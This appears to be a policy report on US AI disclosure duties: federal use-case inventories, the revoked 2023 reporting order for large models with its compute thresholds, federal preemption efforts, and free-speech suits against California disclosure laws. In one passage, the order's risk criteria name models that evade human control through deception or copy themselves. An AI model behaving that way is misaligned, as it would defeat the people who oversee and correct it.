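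Local Law 144 is formally intact but weak in practice. Only a small minority of employers publish audits, and the known readers are mostly researchers and civil-rights advocates. Stricter enforcement could still change that, since the department can demand documents that aren't available online.

### The federal inventories: one duty under two parties

The federal inventories began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. It told civilian agencies to list their unclassified uses of AI every year and to publish the lists where practicable. In December 2022 Congress put the requirement into a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, so a president could no longer end the inventories by revoking an order. The act passed as part of the yearly defense bill, and its Senate sponsors were Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican. It directs the White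 House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to require inventories of current and planned uses.

In March 2024 OMB issued memo M-24-10 to carry out President Biden's AI order of October 2023. The memo kept the yearly public list of AI uses and required more detail, especially on uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess the risks of these uses and get an independent evaluation. Many agencies weren't ready. OMB gave them an extra year to comply for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024).

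Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, which is meant to speed up the government's use of AI. The new memo still kept the inventory. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites M-25-21 as the reason the Board must list its AI uses and publish the list at least once a year. The memo also merged the rights and safety categories into a single "high-impact" category and kept a set of minimum precautions for it.

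OMB's instructions for 2025 narrowed the list by letting agencies report in bulk their uses of AI in ordinary commercial software. OMB considered it impracticable for agencies to describe every such use. But agencies must still certify each year that these uses exist. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) explains that agencies cannot leave them out entirely because they have "to fulfill statutory obligations". This is unusually direct evidence that a statute protected a disclosure duty, since officials wanted a shorter list and the act limited how much they could cut.

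### What the inventories contain

The number of reported uses has grown quickly, but unevenly:

| Inventory | Uses reported | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 1,200 | Current and planned uses at 20 civilian agencies |
| 2023 | just over 700 | Combined government list |
| 2024 | 1,757 | Combined list, probably without some late agencies |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 56 agencies, individually listed uses |

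The last two figures come from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), which describes the change as a 105% increase. The real growth could be smaller or larger. The first combined list for 2024 left out the departments of Transportation and Education, as BABL AI noted, which makes the increase look too big. Bulk reporting of commercial software in 2025 makes it look too small.

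NASA's totals show how much an inventory depends on the way an agency counts. It reported 390 AI uses in 2022, about 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Those swings almost certainly come mostly from changes in counting rather than in how much AI NASA used. When FedScoop asked whether the overall rise in the 2025 inventory reflected better reporting or more AI, Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who had analyzed the inventory, said, "It's probably both and also NASA."

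Auditors have also found errors in the inventories. GAO reviewed 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add missing information and bring their data into line with federal guidance. Agencies still differ widely in how they disclose high-impact uses, according to FedScoop, so a reader can't tell whether an agency with few high-impact entries is cautious or just reports less. This is a serious gap because a tool that helps decide who gets a benefit matters more to the public than one that transcribes meetings.

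Even so, the inventories survive in practice as well as formally. Agencies still filed them for 2025, although a government shutdown caused delays. GAO used the 2023 and 2024 inventories to track the spread of generative AI in the government, and reporters and outside researchers compare the agencies each year. The inventories show which agencies report a use and roughly what it is for, but the totals aren't a reliable measure of how much AI the government uses.

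### Why both have lasted

Local Law 144 has probably lasted in part because it requires so little of employers in practice. A company that dislikes the law can read the definition narrowly, publish nothing and face little risk of a fine. A company that complies can often share an audit with other customers of the same vendor. Neither has much reason to pay for a repeal campaign. Politics may matter too, since few members of the City Council would want to vote against a law on discrimination in hiring. The evidence can't separate the two explanations, but large fines from the department would test them. If low cost protected the law, employers would then start to fight it in court or at the council.

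The burden of the inventories falls on government agencies, which can complain to the White House but can't sue it or hire lobbyists. The inventories are also useful to the administration in power. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* presents the list both as transparency and as evidence of "American leadership in AI". An administration that wants agencies to adopt AI faster can cite a rising total, while critics can search the list for uses that look dangerous.

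The statute protects the inventories more firmly than these shared interests do, but only temporarily. Congress told OMB to require them for five years, ending in early 2028. Unless Congress renews the requirement, the inventories will then depend mainly on a memo that OMB can replace without a vote in Congress.

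## The federal reporting order for large AI models, 2023 to 2025

President Biden created a duty for AI developers to report on their largest models when he issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Congress never passed a statute specifically establishing that duty, and President Trump ended it on January 20, 2025. Agencies still publish the federal AI inventories, which Congress put into statute in 2022.

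### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to report on the model. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

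The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it could do. The model had to be trained on broad data, work in many contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer added safeguards against dangerous uses.

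A company can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. The order therefore set thresholds based on computing power, which applied until Commerce wrote its own:

| | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

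An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, probably because these models are usually much smaller and may be directly relevant to biological weapons.

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government's standards agency, NIST, issued guidance on such tests, those results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influencing events, and a model's ability to copy itself. During that period, a company that had run no tests had no results to report. Section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop a model's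 training or release.

### Estimating training computation

A developer can estimate the computation before training begins. Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a common rule of thumb:

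training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is less than half the general threshold. If the company doubles both the parameters and the tokens, the estimate rises to 1.8 × 10^26 and it has to report. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate counts only the parameters in use.

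A cluster at the reporting threshold could, in about a month, train a model that reaches the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. At its full speed of 10^20 operations per second, the cluster would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would need about 29 days, and it could reach the biological threshold in about 42 minutes.

Computation is easy to measure, and a high threshold exempts nearly all small developers. But computation is an imperfect guide to danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a very large model may be harmless. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to compute thresholds. The order partly addressed this problem by requiring Commerce to update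 the thresholds regularly. State laws on frontier developers have since adopted compute thresholds too.

### Why the order relied on the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law on reporting by AI developers, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute meant to ensure that industry could supply the national defense. It lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. It also lets agencies survey industry for vulnerabilities, as GAO explains, and obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

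Commerce set out its legal reasoning in the Federal Register (2024). It said the government needed to know which companies could supply the most capable models, because makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and security software already used AI. It said the government also needed test results and details of security measures, because the armed forces couldn't depend on models that might fail or that an enemy could manipulate. The government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use highly capable models to develop weapons, according to Commerce.

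The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argued that this stretched the act beyond its text and history. In its view, the act is about producing, stockpiling and acquiring physical goods, and safety disclosures have little to do with that.

Commerce has a fair answer in the text of the act, which expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether industry can support national defense. A survey of who is building large models fits that purpose well, but a permanent duty to report whether a model can copy itself fits less well because it mainly concerns public safety. The revocation left unsettled whether the act authorizes such reporting.

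### The proposal for quarterly reports

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would notify the bureau if they had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large computing cluster, or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

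The proposal changed some of the order's terms. It raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. It left biological models to a separate survey. It also applied the general threshold to a "training run", whereas the order had counted all the computation used to train a model. A company that trained one model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each would have crossed the order's threshold, but it would have crossed the proposed one only if the bureau treated the stages as a single run.

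The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of work for one person. The estimated total is far smaller than the six million staff hours that companies have reportedly spent on conflict minerals.

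Comments closed on October 11, 2024, about 100 days before the change of president. Commerce did not issue a final rule in that time, so the quarterly reporting duty never began and the new administration had no rule to repeal. A final rule would probably have lasted somewhat longer, because repealing it would have required another rulemaking.

### What companies had reported by January 2025

Companies did report, but in answer to a mandatory survey that the bureau sent on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The survey went to companies the bureau had identified as developing or planning large models. On January 29, a White House *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that the government was using the Defense Production Act to compel developers to share safety-test results and other vital information.

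By October 30, 2024, companies had reported their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters to the Commerce Department, according to both the department and the White House *Fact Sheet* (2024) for the order's first anniversary. Neither the department nor the White House named the companies or gave the number of reports. It is also unclear which models the test results covered, since the bureau had written in September that the reporting threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Much of the information therefore probably concerned plans.

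The act keeps such reports confidential unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defense. The public record therefore shows that compulsory reporting took place, but not whether the reports were complete or officials acted on them.

### What the revocation ended, and what it left

Trump had promised before taking office to repeal the order. He did so on his first day with Executive Order 14148, which included Biden's AI order as item (ggg) in a long list, according to CounselStack. The repeal immediately ended the president's instruction to Commerce to require reports and keep the thresholds up to date.

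Undoing the measures that agencies had already adopted under Biden's order required further action. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. It directed the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review, with agencies, everything done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. If they couldn't do this immediately, they had to grant any available exemptions in the meantime.

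The order did not itself repeal those measures. The memo on agencies' use of AI, for example, remained in effect until OMB replaced it in April 2025. The review also covered the hospital software rule, which the health department could repeal only through its own rulemaking.

GAO told Congress in June 2025 that the Defense Production Act's main authorities, including the one for industry surveys, were also still in effect. Commerce could therefore have surveyed developers again without a new statute, but the administration had ended the reporting because it didn't want it.

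### Whether the reports were worth keeping

Trump justified the repeal by arguing that Biden's rules slowed American companies down. In his order of June 2026, he credited growth in the industry partly to "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration. The bureau's estimate of hours gives this argument little support. Security is a better objection, because the reports would have put training plans, cluster locations and protective measures in one place. The bureau itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The list of questions was also open-ended, so a company couldn't know in advance how much the bureau would demand.

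The order also raises a constitutional worry. If a president can use a defense-supply law to demand safety reports from AI developers, a later president could use it to demand other information from other industries. Supporters of AI reporting therefore have reason to want Congress to set the limits.

The main argument for the reports is that they were the government's only compulsory source of information about frontier training. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of Commerce, had begun testing models before release, but under voluntary agreements with two developers. A company can decline such an agreement, or offer a finished model without disclosing its next training run. The order required reports from every developer above the threshold, including on models not yet built.

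Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. When powerful new models appeared that June, the administration abruptly began to restrict them. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, blamed the confusion on a lack of preparation and expert staff, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Regular reports would have given officials earlier notice of the models, but not the experts needed to interpret the reports. No public evidence shows that the 2024 reports changed any decision.

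The order's rollback resembles that of the company-ownership reports, which were also confidential. Once the administration changed, the officials who received the developers' reports could not defend them publicly, and outsiders did not know what they were losing because they had never seen the reports.

### Federal arrangements in late 2026

Voluntary testing continued after the order ended. In May 2026 the government signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had still not joined the program in late June and that the White House was pressing it to do so.

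On June 2, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly provided for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew that draft in May over concerns about competition with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

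Under the new order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers have to ask whether a model is covered, whereas anyone could calculate this from the published threshold in Biden's order. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which the tests stay classified but officials publish a computing or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

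The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but within weeks Commerce used other means to restrict releases. It told Anthropic that the company needed a license before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Commerce official later told a House committee that this decision had not required a review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic announced on June 30 that Commerce had lifted the controls (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

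Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to customers the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company objected to making this the "long-term default". According to PYMNTS, some people in the industry had begun to long for Biden-style regulation.

The White House finalized its framework in August. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in mid-October. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, and doesn't clearly define which capabilities or risks bring a model within its scope.

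Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how voluntary this arrangement is. Just Security, a legal forum, argued that a compulsory permit system would need a statute and that the June order doesn't invoke one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Both can be right, since a company may have no legal duty to submit a model but still fear export controls if it refuses.

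No general federal duty to report on the training of frontier models has replaced the one that Trump revoked. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a separate, nonbinding accord. One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A pending bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency and independent audits.

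## Federal override and free-speech suits against state disclosure laws, 2024 to 2026

After President Trump revoked the federal reporting order, the states became the main source of new AI disclosure duties in the US. The main threats to these state laws from outside the state are preemption by Congress and free-speech suits in federal court. By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any state AI law. Courts had blocked all or part of four California disclosure laws, on social media, children's online safety and climate. The AI company xAI was relying on one of those rulings in a suit against California's law on training data.

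### Attempts in Congress to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority. Every part of a budget bill has to concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban. The Senate adopted her proposal by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025.

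Fewer senators opposed preemption than voted to remove the provision. The compromise had already collapsed, so senators who favored preemption had little to gain from voting for a provision that was about to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Republican leaders soon tried again to pass preemption by adding it to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December 2025.

The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them, whereas the main 2026 proposals include federal rules. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page House draft called the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.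 The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

House Democrats, labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft because it would remove state protections. A safety group quoted by Roll Call also objected, saying the federal duties did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

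The number of disclosure laws the draft would suspend depends on what counts as "development". California's training-data law clearly concerns how companies develop models, but New York City's hiring audits concern how employers use software, so they would probably stand. The bar would last three years, after which states could enforce their laws again unless Congress extended it. By then, companies would have had three years without a reason to maintain their reporting systems.

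The Senate draft that surfaced in September goes well beyond disclosure. According to Stan, its negotiators want AI companies to owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Other bills would add disclosure duties. One of them, the bipartisan AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set disclosure rules for the data behind high-impact models, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

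No preemption bill had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A stand-alone bill normally needs votes from both parties in the Senate, which gives members who want strong federal duties some leverage over those who mainly want to end the state laws.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11, 2025, days after the defense-bill effort failed. An executive order cannot displace a state law. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorized an agency to make can do that. The order therefore tells federal agencies to use the powers they already have:

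| Instruction | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | None unless a court agrees |
| Commerce Department: list burdensome state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | None on its own, but the list guides lawsuits and funding |
| Commerce Department: set conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Binding only if the funding statute allows the conditions |
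| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Could override state laws if Congress gave the FCC that power |
| FTC: explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws | March 11, 2026 | Does not bind courts |

The Attorney General set up the task force in January 2026, and in April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act. The order suggests the task force argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. Neither argument fits disclosure laws well. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers house pigs, although nearly all the affected producers were in other states. A disclosure law that treats local and outside companies alike is therefore hard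 to challenge on commerce grounds. A conflict with federal rules is also hard to show, because no general federal rule on AI disclosure exists.

Commerce's list matters more for transparency. The order told the department to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. A law on the list remains fully enforceable in its own state, but the state faces a higher risk of being sued and of losing money.

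The order directs Commerce to make states with listed laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.45 billion broadband program that Congress created in 2021. The restriction covers funds left over after network construction and applies only as far as federal law allows. The order also asks agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants. The Supreme Court has long required Congress to state funding conditions clearly, and Congress said nothing about AI laws when it created the program. A state that sued would have a good case, but a legislature may hesitate because the state could lose the money immediately and might wait years for a judgment.

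The instruction to the FCC is unusual because it could produce a new disclosure duty. A federal standard might give readers one comparable report on each model instead of several that differ by state, but that report may be less detailed than the state reports it replaces. The FCC would need authority from Congress. It regulates broadcasting, telephone service and other communications, and in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it the power to do so. No FCC disclosure standard for AI models was in force in early December 2026.

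The FTC's assignment has little to do with transparency. It rests on the theory that consumers are deceived when a state law forces a model to change a truthful answer, and a requirement to publish facts about a model does not change its answers.

The order also called for a proposed federal statute, and the White House published its recommendations in March 2026. Trump had ruled out any proposal to preempt state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure (with some exceptions) or a state government's own use of AI.

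States continued to legislate. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Colorado adopted new notice duties in May 2026. The order may have discouraged bills in other states, but there is no record of bills that were never introduced.

### The patchwork argument and the states' reply

Companies that favor preemption argue that a developer usually releases the same model in every state. If states define "training data" or "serious risk" differently, the developer has to study every definition and then either publish several documents or follow the strictest rule everywhere. If it follows the strictest rule, one state's legislature in effect sets policy for people who never elected it. Large companies can afford the lawyers more easily than start-ups can. Food manufacturers made a similar case for the federal nutrition label.

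This argument is strongest when one state requires what another forbids. Disclosure duties seldom conflict this way, because a company can put the facts that several states require into one document. For example, California's training-data law lets companies give general ranges for dataset size, and a more precise figure published for another state would also satisfy it. But overlapping duties still cost money, and a company that uses one document everywhere has to update it whenever any state changes its rules.

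States reply that Congress has not passed a standard to replace theirs. Forty attorneys general from both parties made this argument to Congress in May 2025 when they opposed the ten-year moratorium. They also argued that states had responded first to harms from AI. A federal law with disclosure duties at least as strong as the states' would meet both sides' stated concerns. Much of the dispute is therefore about which should come first, since the 2025 moratorium would have removed the state laws before Congress set a federal standard.

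### Three tests for compelled speech

When a company challenges a disclosure duty under the First Amendment, the court first decides what kind of speech the duty compels. That choice usually determines which of three tests applies, and often who wins:

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
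| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Other rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other rules that dictate what someone says | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

The lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer. His advertisement told clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require that disclosure, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about its own services.

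If a state orders the makers of tutoring software to publish the average improvement in their students' test scores, *Zauderer* would probably apply, because the number is a fact about a product for sale. If the state instead orders them to explain whether their software exposes children to harmful ideas, each company has to decide which ideas are harmful. A court could well treat the answer as an opinion and apply strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive.

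The boundary between these cases has become less clear since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made pregnancy centers post notices about state services, including abortion, which the Court called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how later courts extended this reasoning beyond heated political issues. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a warning about cell phone radiation in 2019. But courts have rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. This should concern anyone drafting laws on AI risk, because experts disagree much more about that subject.

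Judges also disagree about which disclosures *Zauderer* covers. Some apply it to factual disclosures in general. Others would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, because the Supreme Court has clearly applied it only to those. Under this narrower view, almost every AI disclosure requirement would have to meet a stricter test.

### Social media reports and children's risk assessments

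California lost two cases in 2024 over laws that required companies to report on harmful content. AB 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies with yearly revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service and send the state attorney general a report twice a year. The report had to state whether and how the company defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts it had flagged and acted on in each. Companies could face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

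The social media company X Corp. sued, and in December 2023 a trial judge sided with California under *Zauderer*. The judge reasoned that companies only had to report their existing policies, and that a fact does not become controversial because it concerns a controversial issue. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the reports on content categories were probably not commercial speech and that the requirement to file them would likely fail strict scrutiny.

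The two courts differed over whether a definition of hate speech is a fact about a service or an opinion. The appeals judges accepted that a company's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but thought that a report on whether and how it moderates categories chosen by the state would reveal its views on politically charged questions. They said that writing such beliefs into a policy does not turn them into commercial speech (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2024). X Corp. did not challenge the duty to post terms of service on appeal. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the contested reporting duties.

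Critics of AB 587 saw it as indirect censorship. AEI, a free-market think tank, quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick, who thought California wanted to use transparency "as a weapon" to make companies remove content the state disliked. The worry is reasonable, since a company that has to report twice a year on how it handles disinformation may remove more posts to satisfy the official who reads the report. Disclosure laws are often meant to create this kind of pressure. For example, requiring factories to report their toxic releases also gave them a reason to reduce those releases. But California was putting pressure on decisions about speech, which the First Amendment protects far more strongly than pollution.

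In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided in August 2024, the Ninth Circuit considered California's design code for online services that children are likely to use. Before offering a new feature, a business had to write an assessment of how it might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this requirement compelled businesses to give opinions on a contested subject, applied strict scrutiny and kept the requirement blocked. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a second request from NetChoice, a technology trade group, to block the design code (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2025).

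The children's assessments were confidential, and a business had to give them to the attorney general only on request. California argued that this made the free-speech problem smaller, but the Ninth Circuit still applied the First Amendment. A state therefore can't avoid free-speech suits just by having AI developers report in private, although a confidential report puts less public pressure on a company than a published one.

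### Emissions data and climate forecasts

The Ninth Circuit distinguished facts from judgments most clearly on November 9, 2026, in a case about two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Reports on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys were due the day after the ruling. Reports on emissions from suppliers, customers and others in its value chain were to begin in 2027. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

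The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over California's climate disclosure laws. A divided panel let the state enforce the reports on a company's own emissions and energy, but blocked the value-chain reports and the risk reports (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The ruling on each duty matters here because AI laws impose similar ones.

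The majority treated reports of a company's own emissions as commercial speech because they contain facts about its operations that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court comparing the figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The judges applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available. They credited studies in which mandatory reporting led to emissions cuts of about 7% to 8%.

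The court found that reports on emissions in a company's value chain were too remote from its own business to count as commercial speech, and applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect data from other firms or rely on industry averages. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges doubted the accuracy of both methods and thought voluntary reports or the state's own estimates would burden speech less. California had also submitted no relevant evidence that the required reports reduce emissions.

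California's law on climate risk reports would have required a company to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect its strategy. The court considered these judgments subjective and politically contested. It held that the entire law was likely to fail, partly because California could regulate emissions directly.

The ruling is preliminary. The trial court still has to decide whether SB 253 can remain in force without its value-chain reports. If it can't, the reporting requirements the ruling left in place could be struck down too. The split among the judges makes further review more likely.

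A good objection to the court's reasoning is that it could push states toward heavier regulation. If a state can order a company to cut its emissions but can't order it to describe its climate risks, the state might choose to limit emissions because that rule is easier to defend. The court would presumably answer that an emissions limit controls conduct and leaves the company free to say what it likes about climate change.

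### xAI's suit over training data

AB 2013, which California enacted in September 2024, is the first AI transparency law to reach the Ninth Circuit in this line of cases. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers that make generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to develop each system. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size and collection dates, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

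xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, is too vague to follow, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its claim that the summaries would give competitors "a roadmap" to how it trains its models.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal held that the summaries were likely commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. Someone who wants medical information, for example, might check whether a developer trained its model on medical data. xAI argued that the law's real aim was to expose biased data and influence its models' output. Bernal replied that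 the language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that the law itself doesn't require any information about bias.

The vagueness claim also failed at this stage because the statute follows the loose phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list. The trade-secret claim was too abstract to succeed, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

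California's victory was narrow. Bernal was inclined to view the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but declined to apply *Zauderer* because the case had little to do with misleading advertising. Bernal instead applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test and found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood. Later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than necessary.

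On appeal, xAI argues that commercial speech covers only proposals to do business, that it has no economic reason to publish the summaries, and that AB 2013 resembles the social media law in *X Corp.* Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, responds that drug makers have no economic reason to list side effects either. The brief compares the summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI made the same comparison when arguing that its data were trade secrets. It also cites a 2025 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit treated an Oregon law on drug-price reports as a regulation of commercial speech, finding that the speech communicated economic information about products and had no independent expressive meaning.

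*xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute's page on its own brief, supports a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products. The free-speech group argues that transparency serves people as citizens as well as consumers. California made a similar argument about the public's interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

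The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026 and had published no decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Bernal's March 4 order therefore remained the latest ruling, and AB 2013 remained in force.

The climate decision probably helps California, because a developer's choice of training data is part of its own operations, much like a factory's emissions. But some of the twelve topics are easier to attack than others. A developer may have to draw a legal conclusion about other people's material to report whether a dataset includes copyrighted works. xAI also objects to explaining how each dataset serves the system's "intended purpose", though such an explanation need not take a political position.

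AI developers have split over the law. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by the advocacy group CAIDP, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. It is less certain how useful the required summaries of training data are. According to Popular AI, an illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained its model on a particular drawing may learn the name of a dataset and when the developer collected it. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

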